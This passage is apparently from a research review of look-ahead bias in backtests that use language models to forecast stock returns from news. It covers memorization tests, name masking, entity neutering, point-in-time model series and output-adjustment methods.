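Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, instead tested for leakage with events that nobody could have predicted from the text provided. They gave Llama 2 earnings calls from September to November 2019 and asked it to predict the risks each company would face. Some answers mentioned Covid-19, a name that did not exist until February 2020. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, put the share of such answers at over 25 percent, while Yan and Tang, in *DatedGPT*, put it at 6.8 percent. Either figure is clear evidence of leakage, since the correct share is zero. Yan and Tang add that the words "pandemic" and "supply chain" also appeared significantly more often in predictions for 2020 than in those for 2019, so deleting every answer that mentions Covid-19 would not solve the problem.

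### Telling a model to ignore the future

Many researchers add an instruction such as "use only information available before this date". Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested this by telling GPT-4o that its knowledge ended in December 2010, then asking for the first published estimate of US economic growth in each quarter. They counted an answer as right if it was on the correct side of 2.5 percent. The instruction had no effect when it was only in the system message, which sets general rules for a conversation. GPT-4o was right for 98 percent of quarters both before and after the false cutoff. When the instruction was also in the question itself, GPT-4o refused to answer for 38 of the 51 quarters after the cutoff and was right for 69 percent of the rest.

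Telling a model to ignore later knowledge did little to stop it from recalling share prices. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o not to use any knowledge from after the previous day, it still got the direction of the S&P 500 right on 70 percent of days before its true knowledge cutoff, compared with 81 percent without the instruction. In another test, covering 2009 to 2023, they gave it a false cutoff at the end of 2015. It was right on 97 percent of days before the false cutoff and 98 percent after.

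Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, found that instructions change a model's stated knowledge more than they change its answers. They wrote multiple-choice questions about 2,226 dated US facts, such as inflation rates, month-end share prices and interest-rate decisions. For their main measure, they dropped numerical questions that a model could answer correctly by repeating the previous month's value. Random guessing would score about 27 percent on the remaining questions.

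GPT-5 answered 76 percent of these questions correctly. Choosing from four options is easier than recalling a price unaided, but guessing would be right only about a quarter of the time. When the prompt asked for a prediction without giving a date, 39 percent of the answers included a statement that the model already knew the outcome. When the prompt asked for an answer as of the end of the previous month, that share fell to 1 percent, but accuracy fell only from 76 to 75 percent. One answer contained both a denial that the model knew Intel's closing price for January 2021 and a prediction of 55.51 dollars, which was exactly right.

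Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that telling a model to ignore what it remembers can't make a backtest reliable, even if the instruction lowers accuracy. The model may have inferred a correct forecast or recalled the outcome. If the forecast is wrong, the model may have ignored what it remembered, or it may have imitated a forecaster who knows less. The answers therefore can't show what a model without later knowledge would have predicted. The researchers extend this argument to models fine-tuned to forget.

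The argument holds for any single answer, but with thousands of answers a researcher can compare cases where the model recalls the outcome with cases where it doesn't.

### Does the memory reach the forecast?

A test by Lopez-Lira and colleagues shows why this comparison is needed. They gave GPT-4o the two previous closing values and asked it to "forecast" the S&P 500's close instead of asking what it was. The share of days on which it got the direction right fell from 81 to 49 percent, although all the days were before the cutoff. GPT-4o had stored many of the outcomes but did not use them, so in the formula L was high and γ was about zero. The test does not show whether γ is also zero when a model reads headlines.

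*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* tests this in two stages. The first measures L with the query from the Kodak example, which contains a company's name, its ticker and a date but no news. Llama has to answer "up", "down" or "unknown". Before a language model picks a word, it assigns a probability to every possible one, and the researchers record the probabilities of these three. They define lookahead propensity (LAP) as

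LAP = P(up) + P(down)

LAP is near 1 when the model answers with a direction and near 0 when it answers "unknown". The researchers calculated it for 91,357 Bloomberg headlines about 1,587 companies from 2012 to 2023. The model put nearly all the probability on "unknown" for 42 percent of company-days, and LAP was at least 0.95 for 23 percent. Average LAP peaked at about 0.88 in 2020. In 2024, after Llama's stated cutoff of December 2023, LAP stayed below 0.0001.

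A model can assign a high probability to the wrong direction, so the researchers checked whether its recalled direction, measured as P(up) − P(down), matched actual returns. An increase of 1 in this measure was associated with a next-day return that was 0.26 percent higher. The relationship came entirely from the half of the sample with higher LAP.

Llama had therefore stored something about these days, but probably not much. Returns in this sample have a standard deviation of about 4.3 percent, so if the typical daily move is about 2 percent, reliable memory would produce a coefficient near 2. The actual coefficient of 0.26 implies that a confident answer was right only about 56 percent of the time, so most of Llama's confident answers were not accurate memories like the one about Kodak.

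The second stage adds the headline. The researchers asked Llama whether each headline was good (1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the company's share price, and estimated

next-day return = φ × label + η × LAP + δ × (label × LAP)

with further terms for each company and date. If memory affects the labels, they should predict returns better when LAP is high, so δ should be positive. It was 0.162, with a t-statistic of 3.64. When LAP was 0, a headline labelled good was followed by a return 14 basis points higher than a neutral one. When LAP was 1, the difference was 30 basis points. Without the LAP terms, the average was 21. If the whole interaction reflects memory, about a third of the labels' apparent predictive power comes from recall.

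That condition may not hold, because LAP is highest in periods such as 2020, when prices moved more than usual. In such periods, good and bad news would have larger effects on prices, so even labels from a model with no memory of the outcomes would predict larger moves. The terms for each company and date remove differences in average returns, but not differences in how strongly prices react to news.

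The researchers' check on 2024 is inconclusive. The interaction was not significant that year (t = 1.06), which they interpret as the disappearance of memory. But LAP was almost exactly zero for every 2024 headline, so the regression had no high-LAP headlines to compare with low-LAP ones and could hardly have detected an interaction.

A more informative result from 2024 is that the difference between good and neutral headlines was 44 basis points, twice as large as before the cutoff. Market conditions may explain part of the increase, but the difference would probably have shrunk if Llama's earlier success had depended mainly on memory.

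LAP may also miss some of what a model has memorized. In Qian and colleagues' test, GPT-5 picked the right share price 59 percent of the time but reported knowing it in only 5 percent of cases. The gap was smaller for the other three large models, including Llama-3.3-70B, but all of them had memorized more share prices than they reported. Memory may therefore also improve predictions for some headlines with a LAP near zero, so the estimate of 14 basis points may be slightly too high as a measure of reading alone.

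#### Earnings calls

The same researchers applied the test to 106,994 earnings calls from 2006 to 2020. They gave Llama the start of each transcript and had it predict whether the company would raise or cut its capital spending. For the recall query, they asked Llama, without the transcript, whether spending rose or fell two quarters later. For Amazon in the third quarter of 2020, Llama put a probability of 0.97 on a rise, and spending did rise, from 5.5 to 9.0 percent of assets.

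Amazon is unusual, however, since LAP exceeded 0.5 for only 2.1 percent of the calls. The interaction was positive but barely significant (t = 2.01). A one-standard-deviation increase in LAP strengthened the effect of Llama's predictions by about 12 percent, compared with 32 percent for headlines. Memory seems to be a smaller problem for calls than for headlines, probably because journalists write much less about a company's quarterly spending than about its share price.

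For both headlines and calls, Llama's more confident predictions were also more accurate, and this was independent of LAP. Confidence in a reading is separate from recall of the outcome, so a researcher can't remove memorised answers by discarding the most confident predictions.

### Was the text in the training data?

Membership inference tests whether a model's training data included a particular text. In the strictest version, researchers give the model the first half of the text and check whether it completes the rest word for word. Ludwig and colleagues tried this on 10,000 financial headlines from 2019, and GPT-4o completed 60 of them exactly. When they told it to ignore later information, it completed 73. Some of these completions may be stock phrases that a model could produce without having been trained on the headline. But a model can learn from a text without being able to recite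 it.

Less strict methods use the probabilities that a model assigns to each word of a text. The usual measure is the loss:

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

The invented sentence "Norvale shares closed at 52.26" has five tokens if each word and the price count as one. A model that has never seen it might assign the tokens probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.001, for a loss of 2.07. After training on the sentence, the probabilities might be 0.3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6, for a loss of 0.66. The price accounts for most of the difference because it is the only part that is hard to guess. The Min-K% method therefore averages over only the least probable tokens, usually the lowest fifth. Another method divides the model's loss by a reference model's loss, so that a sentence doesn't look familiar just because it is simple.

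*MemGuard-Alpha* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested five such methods on seven open models with up to 7 billion parameters, using prompts about 50 large US companies from 2019 to 2024. The models had different cutoffs, so a date in 2022, for example, fell within the training period of some models but not others. The paper measured how well the scores separated these two groups, using the probability that a randomly chosen model from the first group looks more familiar with a prompt than one from the second. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

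Detection success with the raw scores was between 0.64 and 0.99, but the scores reflected differences between models and gave almost no information about what each model remembered. Models differ in the probabilities they assign to any text, seen or unseen, and the models with later cutoffs were also newer and mostly larger. When Roy and colleagues compared each score with the same model's usual level, success fell to between 0.487 and 0.537.

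An earlier version of the study, from March 2026, reported that filtering out suspicious forecasts raised a portfolio's Sharpe ratio to 4.11. Roy and colleagues have withdrawn that claim. They had deducted trading costs from the comparison portfolios but not from their own. They had also treated test dates about three weeks apart as consecutive trading days, which inflated every Sharpe ratio several times over. Their filter had removed nothing on 57 percent of stock-date pairs. After the corrections, no filter beat the unfiltered portfolio, and dropping the weakest model worked better than any of the filters.

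The negative result may not apply to much larger models, which memorise more. A more basic limitation of membership inference in finance is that it tests whether the model is familiar with the text in the prompt, while backtesters need to know whether the model has stored the outcome. The training data may lack Norvale's announcement but include the next day's report on its share price. The recall query behind LAP suits this purpose better because it tests recall of the outcome itself.

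### What a training cutoff guarantees

Testing only on news from after a model's stated cutoff avoids these problems if that cutoff is accurate. Qian and colleagues checked stated cutoffs by finding the last quarter for which a model's answers were still clearly better than guessing. For GPT-5, it was the third quarter of 2024, which matches OpenAI's stated cutoff of September 2024. For Llama-3.3-70B, it was the second quarter of 2021, ten quarters before the stated cutoff of December 2023, although the model still responded that it had knowledge of periods up to early 2023.

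The stated cutoffs in this test were therefore accurate or cautious. The gap for Llama also affects how to interpret LAP, which measures whether a model gives a definite answer. The collapse in LAP in 2024 may partly reflect what Llama has learned about its own cutoff, and a high LAP for 2022 may reflect confidence without knowledge.

A model may still know some facts from after its measured cutoff, because Qian and colleagues place the cutoff where accuracy falls below the midpoint between its 2015–2020 level and guessing. GPT-5 answered 33 percent of the questions about later dates correctly, and 39 percent when asked to predict the answers as of the previous month, compared with 27 percent for guessing. It may have extrapolated from existing trends, or its training data may include a little newer text. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training data contained a small amount of text from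 after the model's stated cutoff of September 2021.

Developers can also change a model after its release. Ludwig and colleagues warn that companies may keep fine-tuning closed models, and that headlines researchers send to a model may end up in later training data. They cite a study in which GPT-4o's answers to identical prompts changed from month to month without any announced update. Fine-tuning doesn't necessarily add knowledge of events, and Lopez-Lira and colleagues know of no evidence that training on human feedback extends what a model knows. But outsiders can't check whether fine-tuning has added such knowledge to a closed model.

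#### The condition for a valid test

Ludwig and colleagues state formally what a test needs. A researcher measures a model's average error on a sample of texts and wants to know its error on a wider population, such as all future headlines. The sample gives the right answer if

E[ Σ (P(T | sampled) / P(T) − 1) × error ] = 0

The sum runs over the texts in the sample. T records whether a text was in the training data, and P(T) is the probability of that status given what the researcher knows. Suppose a headline was in the training data, and the chance of this for a randomly chosen headline is 40 percent. If the researcher took it from a free archive that developers also use, the chance rises to 80 percent, and the term in brackets is 0.8 / 0.4 − 1 = 1. These terms average zero across all texts, so the sum works like a covariance. If the model makes smaller errors on texts with positive terms,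 the test makes it look better than it is. Ludwig and colleagues compare this to omitted-variable bias, in which a regression gives a wrong answer because it leaves out something that affects the result.

The safest way to meet the condition is to test an open model only on text written after its developer published the weights (the trained parameters). The training data can't contain such text, so every term is zero.

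Ludwig and colleagues also accept a random sample from a known collection, because random selection is unrelated to what was in the training data. This isn't enough for a trading test, which has to show how the model will do on next year's headlines. A random sample of headlines from 2000 to 2020 gives a correct estimate of the model's error only on headlines from that period, with whatever help it got from memory.

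Their third option, confidential documents, has a similar weakness when the outcome is a share price. A model that never saw a bank's private note about Norvale from March 2021 could still have learned from the web how Norvale's share price moved afterwards. Lopez-Lira and colleagues make the same point, that a model can learn an outcome from other texts even if it has never seen the one in the prompt. For asset prices, both the news and the return that follows it have to come after the training data ends.

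By this standard, the last 14 months of Lopez-Lira and Tang's 32-month test of GPT-4 are stronger evidence than the first 18. They used a version of the model that OpenAI froze in March 2023. If OpenAI left it unchanged, it can't have stored any outcome from those last 14 months. For the earlier months, which start in October 2021, the test assumes that OpenAI's stated training cutoff is accurate and that the small amount of later text in the training data didn't affect the results.

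## Removing the memory: masked text and point-in-time models

Researchers who backtest a model on news from before its training cutoff have two main ways to keep memorized outcomes out of the forecasts. They can mask the text by removing names and other details that identify the event, or they can use a point-in-time model, which was trained without any text from after the forecast date. Masking is cheap and works with any model, but some of the details it removes are part of the news. Point-in-time models can use the complete headline, but the ones researchers can afford to train are far weaker than GPT-4.

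### Masking the company's name

Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, replaced company names in headlines with "Blahblahblah". Their program replaced text that closely matched a company's official name, as well as abbreviations such as "IBM". It also replaced up to 20 products or services per company, such as Microsoft's "Xbox", using a list from a public Google database. The masking was incomplete, and one masked headline still mentioned "Halo Infinite", a Microsoft game.

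They then asked GPT-3.5 Lopez-Lira and Tang's question about each headline twice, once with the original text and once with the masked text. They used 129,431 web headlines about 6,723 companies with a median value of $2.6 billion, and 181,908 Reuters headlines about 678 companies in the S&P 500 with a median value of $57 billion. Each trade began at the first market open or close after the news, so the long-short portfolios' returns include only the drift after that point. The table shows these returns in basis points per day, before costs. GPT-3.5's training cutoff was September 2021.

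| Headlines | Period | Original | Masked | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | January 2015 – September 2021 | 25.1 | 31.0 | 0.066 |
| Reuters | January 2015 – September 2021 | 10.7 | 13.8 | 0.017 |
| Web | October 2021 – December 2022 | 16.3 | 11.1 | 0.23 |
| Reuters | October 2021 – December 2022 | 6.1 | 12.2 | 0.064 |

(Glasserman and Lin's text gives the Reuters difference before the cutoff as 4.37 bp, but that is the difference between two standard deviations. The average returns differ by 3.10 bp.)

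Before the cutoff, memory of the outcomes should have favoured the original headlines, yet trading on the masked ones earned more with both news sources. Glasserman and Lin conclude that the memory was outweighed by a distraction effect, in which general knowledge of a company interferes with the reading of its news. Their example is the neutral headline "Google to announce 2019 Q3 earnings tomorrow". A model may answer "bad" from memory of the poor earnings that followed, which is look-ahead bias, or "good" from general knowledge that Google did well in 2019, which is distraction. Distraction can also affect forecasts from after the cutoff, because the model still has general knowledge about companies.

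In practice the two are hard to separate. When Pfizer agreed to buy Allergan for 160 billion dollars, GPT-3.5 rated the headline bad for Allergan if it saw the company's name and good if it didn't. Allergan's shares rose 6 percent in the next trading period, but fell 15 percent when the deal collapsed six months later. GPT-3.5 may have remembered the collapse. If so, it was using knowledge of the future, but of an event too far ahead to help with a one-day forecast. Glasserman and Lin suspect that most of the distraction before the cutoff came from knowledge of later events.

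The evidence for the effect is suggestive at best. Only one of the four differences is significant at the 5 percent level, and the original text did better for web headlines after the cutoff. A regression of returns on the scores supports the effect for Reuters headlines before the cutoff. The coefficient was 15.7 bp with the names and 20.9 bp without them, and the difference was highly significant. For web headlines, the difference was not significant in either period.

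Glasserman and Lin suggest that masking helps because GPT-3.5 is overconfident about companies it knows. The average loss was 138 bp when it misjudged an original Reuters headline but rated the masked version neutral, and 91 bp in the reverse case. However, including the name also led to many correct answers where the masked version was rated neutral. Weighting every combination of answers by its frequency gives an average gain of between 11 and 12 bp per trade, with or without the names. The advantage of masking therefore seems to depend on how the trades are grouped into daily portfolios.

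### Later models read better with the names

*Anonymization and Information Loss* repeated the comparison with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and o3-mini, and found the opposite. All three models have a cutoff of October 2023, and the main sample consists of 7,382 earnings calls from November 2023 to December 2024, so the models could not have memorized the outcomes. When GPT-4o-mini scored the original transcripts, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 2.49 percent higher return on the day of the call. After a program had replaced names, numbers and dates with labels such as "ORG_1", the figure was 2.33 percent. For GPT-4o, it fell further, from 2.53 to 2.01 percent. The original text also did better in a test with 52,716 news headlines.

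The newer study shows that knowledge of a company helps later models to read its news, but it doesn't quite refute the distraction effect. It measured returns on the day of the news, which include the initial reaction, whereas Glasserman and Lin measured drift. Knowing a company could help a model predict how investors will react at first, yet be useless or harmful for predicting what happens afterwards. The masking also differed, since Glasserman and Lin left the numbers in place.

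According to the study, masking can hide whether news is good or bad. An annual income of 10 million dollars would be terrible for Apple and excellent for a company that had never made a profit, but the masked sentence is the same for both. To find out which details mattered, the researchers masked one kind at a time. Removing numbers, or the names of companies and people, lowered the scores most. Removing places made little difference, and removing the remaining details, such as products and laws, slightly improved the scores. Headlines are especially vulnerable to masking because the program replaced 38 percent of their text, compared with 16 percent of the transcripts.

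The study's estimate that masking caused a 67 percent loss of information is too high. It comes from putting the original and masked scores into the same regression, where the coefficient on the masked score fell from 2.33 to 0.78. But the two scores have a correlation of about 0.87, so they mostly explain the same returns. With that correlation, the coefficients from separate regressions, 2.49 for the original score and 2.33 for the masked one, are enough to imply a joint coefficient of about 0.7 for the masked score. The 6 percent drop from 2.49 to 2.33 is a better measure of the effect of masking on GPT-4o-mini. For GPT-4o, the corresponding drop was 21 percent.

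Nor did better concealment always cost more. The researchers tried three ways of masking the transcripts and asked GPT-4o-mini to name each company afterwards.

| Masked by | Companies recognised | Years recognised | Return per standard deviation of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original text) | – | – | 2.49% |
| Small tagging program | 82% | 45% | 2.37% |
| Larger tagging program | 57% | 15% | 2.33% |
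| GPT-4o-mini | 19% | 21% | 2.44% |

GPT-4o-mini hid the companies' identities best and lost the least information. It replaced a smaller share of the text than either tagging program. A language model can judge from context whether a detail identifies the company, while a tagging program replaces every date and number it finds.

The study also tested whether masking had removed any effect of memory. If GPT-4o-mini had memorized returns from before its cutoff, masking should have weakened the scores more in that period than afterwards. Instead, the gap between original and masked scores was about the same in the year before the cutoff as afterwards, and the original scores were slightly less informative before it. Masked scores were no more accurate for companies that GPT-4o-mini could still identify. Memory therefore probably contributed little to these scores, which fits the low lookahead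 propensity that *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* found for earnings calls. The study made this comparison only for calls, so the result may not carry over to headlines.

### Entity neutering

Hiding a company's name is often not enough to stop a model from recognizing it. With "Kodak" removed, the headline about its loan still describes a company whose shares tripled on a loan to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs, and few companies fit that description. Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that models can work out names and dates from very little context.

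Joseph Engelberg, Asaf Manela, William Mullins and Luka Vulicevic developed a stronger method called entity neutering. A language model masks the identifying terms and then paraphrases the text. A separate model tries to name the company, and if it succeeds, the procedure starts again. A neutered version of the Kodak headline might be "Company's shares surge on public loan for a new line of business". This no longer identifies Kodak, but it also omits the pandemic and the size of the rise.

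The group neutered more than 500,000 financial news articles. According to Mullins, ChatGPT and other models identified the companies no more often than by chance. Among the articles whose companies the models couldn't identify, the sentiment of the original and the neutered text agreed more than 90 percent of the time, and the two predicted returns about equally well. This is the best evidence that masking can hide a company without destroying the useful information in the news. It also suggests that neither memory nor distraction had a large net effect on these articles. But the comparison leaves out articles that remained identifiable, and those probably include coverage of the famous events that a model is most likely to have memorized.

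The group treats the difference between the two versions as an upper bound on look-ahead bias. The reasoning is that neutering removes some real information along with the memory, so the difference should be larger than the effect of memory alone. This holds only if the distraction effect is small, because

difference = memory + lost information − distraction

Suppose memory adds 5 bp to the return from the original headlines, the information removed by masking adds 2 bp, and distraction subtracts 4 bp. The original headlines then return 5 + 2 − 4 = 3 bp more than the masked ones, which is less than the 5 bp that memory adds. If Glasserman and Lin's results are right, this difference can be negative even though look-ahead bias can't be.

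### A new model for every year

A point-in-time model avoids these problems because its training text predates the news it is tested on. Researchers train a series of models, called vintages, each on text published up to the end of a given year. A backtest uses the 2014 vintage for news from 2015, the 2015 vintage for news from 2016, and so on.

He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, built two such series with vintages from 1999 to 2024. ChronoBERT, an encoder, has 149 million parameters, and ChronoGPT, which predicts the next word, has 124 million. The main obstacle was the shortage of old text. The researchers collected 7 billion tokens of good-quality text from before 2000 and trained the first ChronoBERT on it for dozens of passes. For each later vintage, they continued training the previous year's model on the new year's text. The 1999 ChronoBERT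 did well for its size on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. It scored 84.7, compared with 84.5 for the original BERT and 86.3 for Llama 3.1, which is more than 50 times larger.

The researchers turned each company's daily headlines into embeddings and used a regression on earlier data to forecast the next day's return. From 2008 to July 2023, buying the tenth of shares with the highest forecasts and selling short the lowest tenth gave these Sharpe ratios, before costs and with equal holdings:

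| Model | Training text ends | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 2023 | 4.90 |
| ChronoBERT | Year before the news | 4.80 |
| ChronoGPT | Year before the news | 4.48 |
| BERT | 2018 | 4.18 |
| FinBERT | 2019 | 3.86 |
| StoriesLM | 1963 | 3.42 |

He et al. conclude that look-ahead bias is modest in this application. The similar results for ChronoBERT and Llama are only moderate evidence for this, because the models differ in size and design as well as in training text. The StoriesLM result is more striking. Its Sharpe ratio was 70 percent of Llama's, even though its training text consists of news up to 1963 and so can't contain any returns from the test period. The researchers also ran the whole test with each vintage of ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT. Vintages trained on text from the test period did about as well as those that weren't.

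This agrees with what Didisheim and colleagues found for monthly returns. Both tests used embeddings, and the regression on those embeddings can make up for a model's poor reading of the text. There is no such correction when the model has to answer "good" or "bad".

#### Teaching an old model to answer questions

Developers teach models to follow instructions with examples written mostly by present-day people or recent models, so the examples can contain recent knowledge. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, therefore had GPT-4.1 check each example for anything that was unknown or unimportant before 2000. They kept about 425,000 examples that GPT-4.1 passed with full confidence.

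The fine-tuned models follow instructions poorly. An automatic judge preferred their answers to those of Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small Alibaba model trained on about 31 times as much text, only 13 to 17 percent of the time. In a test on news headlines, the point-in-time model had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, compared with 1.76 for a conventional model. He and colleagues infer that at least 54 percent of the predictability remains without look-ahead bias. They say "at least" because the point-in-time model's weaker reading ability must explain some of the gap. The logic is sound, but the percentage is imprecise because each Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.25 over a sample of this length.

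### DatedGPT

The best way to separate memory from ability is to compare vintages of the same model. Yan and Tang did this with DatedGPT, a series of twelve models from March 2026 with training cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. They gave every model the same design and 1.3 billion parameters, and trained each from scratch on about 100 billion tokens of web text, so the later models had newer training text but not more of it. They selected pages by the date a web crawler saved them. A page saved in 2015 may be much older, but it can't contain anything from 2016.

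For the fine-tuning, DeepSeek-V4-Pro turned documents from each year into questions and answers. It could use only words from the document and a fixed list of function words such as "and" or "they", and a program discarded any question-answer pair that broke this rule. This makes it hard for later facts to get into the training data. DeepSeek could still choose questions that seem important in hindsight, but that is a much smaller risk.

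The test used 61,290 combinations of company and day with news headlines from 2014 to 2024. Each model labelled the headlines good, neutral or bad, and the researchers related the labels to the next day's return. They excluded memory by having each headline labelled by the vintage from the year before it, and allowed memory by having the 2024 vintage label all the headlines. They did the same with ChronoGPT and with PIT-4B, a series of 4-billion-parameter models that Bryan Kelly and colleagues trained on 1 trillion tokens of dated text. The table shows how many basis points the next day's return rose for each standard deviation increase in the signal.

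| Model | Without later text | With later text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT, fine-tuned | 28.3 | 33.0 | 4.7 |
| PIT-4B | 29.6 | 32.7 | 3.1 |
| PIT-4B, fine-tuned | 5.9 | 9.7 | 3.8 |
| DatedGPT, before fine-tuning | 4.9 | 5.9 | 1.0 |
| ChronoGPT, fine-tuned | 5.8 | 0.0 | −5.8 |

Later text accounts for only 14 percent of the effect for DatedGPT and 9 percent for PIT-4B, the two models that predicted returns well. The differences it makes are small compared with the uncertainty, since each of these four estimates has a standard error of a little over 2 bp. They are also small compared with the effect of fine-tuning, which raised DatedGPT's result by 23 bp and lowered PIT-4B's by 24 bp.

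Even the 4.7 bp may not all come from memory, because the later DatedGPT vintage may read slightly better. Yan and Tang argue that better training data can't explain the 4.7 bp, since every DatedGPT vintage had the same amount of text and PIT-4B's clean results were stable after 2014. But DatedGPT's average score on language tests still rose from 39.4 for the 2013 vintage to 41.8 for the 2024 one.

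#### The look-ahead premium

Yan and Tang report a much larger figure, a "lookahead premium" of 26.4 bp for DatedGPT and 40.1 bp for PIT-4B. It comes from splitting the label of the 2024 vintage, s_b, into the label of the clean vintage, s_f, and the rest:

s_b = s_f + (s_b − s_f)

If the clean vintage labels a headline neutral (0) and the 2024 vintage labels it good (1), the rest is 1. The researchers then estimate

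next-day return = β₁ × s_f + β₂ × (s_b − s_f)

with further terms for each company and date. A positive β₂ means that when the two vintages disagree, returns tend to follow the 2024 vintage. The premium is β₂ multiplied by the standard deviation of the rest. It is not the amount by which memory raises the model's results, which is 4.7 bp for DatedGPT and 3.1 bp for PIT-4B.

β₂ was highly significant for both models (t = 10.65 and 10.98), but this doesn't prove that the 2024 vintage used its memory. A second opinion usually adds information, even if it comes from a reader with no knowledge of the future. Suppose two vintages have no memory of the outcomes, and each one's label equals the true value of the news plus an independent error. If the errors vary as much as the news does, the best forecast is

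(s_f + s_b) / 3 = ⅔ × s_f + ⅓ × (s_b − s_f)

Here β₂ is ⅓ without any memory. A fair test would compare the premium with that of two clean vintages, such as the 2014 and 2015 vintages labeling headlines from 2017. Only the excess over this benchmark would be evidence of memory.

All these models are also small, so their results are weak evidence about GPT-4's memory. For Llama-3.3-70B, recall might explain about a third of the labels' predictive power, compared with 14 percent for DatedGPT, but the two methods differ too much to compare the figures precisely.

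#### Checking that a vintage is clean

A point-in-time model relies on accurate dates for its training text. He and colleagues warn that recorded publication dates can be wrong, for example when an old printed document has been scanned. They checked for leaks by asking each vintage to complete sentences about US presidents. No ChronoBERT vintage named a future president before that person's first election win, though the 2020 vintage named Trump as the winner of the 2024 election. This test would reveal a large leak but could miss a few misdated market reports.

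Yan and Tang ran a check closer to the task, measuring perplexity on company headlines from each quarter. Perplexity is low when a model predicts a text well. For the 2020 vintage, it began to rise steadily at the training cutoff, and the other vintages did the same at theirs. This is good evidence that the models were not trained on any significant number of later headlines.

The larger drawback of point-in-time models is that they are less capable. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, the 2024 DatedGPT scored 23.7 percent, about the same as guessing. Google's Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, scores 78 percent. A model as weak as DatedGPT can classify a profit warning as bad news, but it probably can't identify who gains from a cancelled takeover, the kind of task where GPT-4 has the clearest advantage over older methods.

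### Adjusting the output of a large model

Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, try to keep the ability of a large model while suppressing what it remembers. They leave the large model unchanged and fine-tune two small ones. One learns the material that the large model should forget, such as text from after 2010, and the other learns material that it may keep. Whenever the large model is about to pick a token, the method multiplies its probability P by a correction:

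adjusted probability ∝ P × (q / p)^α

Here p is the probability from the small model with the forbidden material, q is the probability from the other small model, and α sets the strength of the correction. ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. If the forbidden material makes a token more likely, q / p is below 1 and the token loses probability. If the material makes no difference, the correction has no effect.

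Suppose a large model forecasts Norvale's share price in 2015 and gives "up" a probability of 0.9 and "down" 0.1. The small model with the later text gives 0.8 and 0.2, and the other small model gives 0.5 and 0.5. With α = 1, the products are 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.56 for "up" and 0.1 × 0.5 / 0.2 = 0.25 for "down", which rescale to 0.69 and 0.31. With α = 2, the rescaled probabilities are 0.36 and 0.64, so the forecast changes from a rise to a fall.

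The value of α can therefore determine the result, and a backtester has no obvious way to choose it. On a general benchmark for forgetting, Merchant and Levy chose the value that brought the model closest to one retrained without the forbidden text. No such retrained version exists for a frontier model, and a backtester who had one could use it directly instead of adjusting the original.

Their main test in finance used company takeovers. They chose 41 large deals that the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 could recall and the 4-billion-parameter version mostly couldn't. They then asked the large model which companies each buyer might acquire, as if it were the end of the year before the deal. After the adjustment, the model named the real targets significantly less often. It kept almost all its general ability, with its MMLU score falling from 77.9 to 77.6 percent. A variant that blocks the most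 suspicious tokens lowered the score to 75.1 percent. Running two 4-billion-parameter models alongside the large one takes about 30 percent more computing.

For the 41 known deals in the test, the researchers could train a small model on exactly the facts they wanted to suppress. A backtest on headlines would be much harder, because it would need small models that had learned the later returns of thousands of companies, and small models store such details poorly. If neither small model has learned what happened to Norvale, p and q are equal and the method leaves the large model's memory unchanged. The small models must also predict answers in the same format as the large one, or the correction becomes noise. Merchant and Levy did not test the method on headlines or returns.

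*Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) proposes FinCAD, a related method for financial backtests. FinCAD searches for a prompt that brings out the model's memorized information, then suppresses the influence of that information on the forecast. The strength of the correction depends on the company and the date, so it can be strong for Kodak in July 2020 and weak for a company with little coverage.

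### Choosing a method

| Method | What it removes | What it costs | What remains unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking names | The most direct cue for recall | 2 to 21% of the link between scores and same-day returns, in tests on earnings calls | Whether the model recognises the event from other details |
| Entity neutering | All details by which a second model could identify the company | Sentiment changes in up to 10% of articles | Whether a stronger model could still identify it, and what the paraphrase lost |
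| Point-in-time model | All knowledge from after the cutoff, if the dates are right | Most of the ability of a frontier model | Misdated text, and how much a larger model would remember |
| Output adjustment | The influence of facts that the small models have learned | Up to 3 points on MMLU | Whether other memories remain, and whether α is right |

Masking and neutering are the only practical choices for closed models such as GPT-4, because output adjustment needs a score for every possible token, which companies rarely release. A researcher can measure how much masking itself lowers returns by applying it to news from after the cutoff, where there is no memory to remove. If masking lowers returns by 2 bp after the cutoff and by 6 bp before it, the 4 bp difference is a reasonable estimate of the effect of memory, provided the news is otherwise similar.

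Point-in-time models give the firmest guarantee against memory of later events, and they will probably improve as researchers train larger ones. But more money can't fix the shortage of old text. For the period before 2000, He and colleagues found 7 billion tokens of suitable text, while frontier models train on trillions. A backtest that starts in 1999 can't use a point-in-time model as capable as GPT-4 until someone learns to train one on far less text.

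## Pre-registered, live and post-cutoff tests

Masking and point-in-time models let researchers keep using old news. Researchers can avoid the memory problem more directly by testing a model on news from after its training ended, or by collecting its forecasts live, before anyone knows the outcome. Lopez-Lira and Tang's test of GPT-4 stopped in May 2024. In two newer studies of large US companies, models found no drift that a trader could have used, but a newer live test with web search reported returns far above the market's.

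### Fixing the plan in advance

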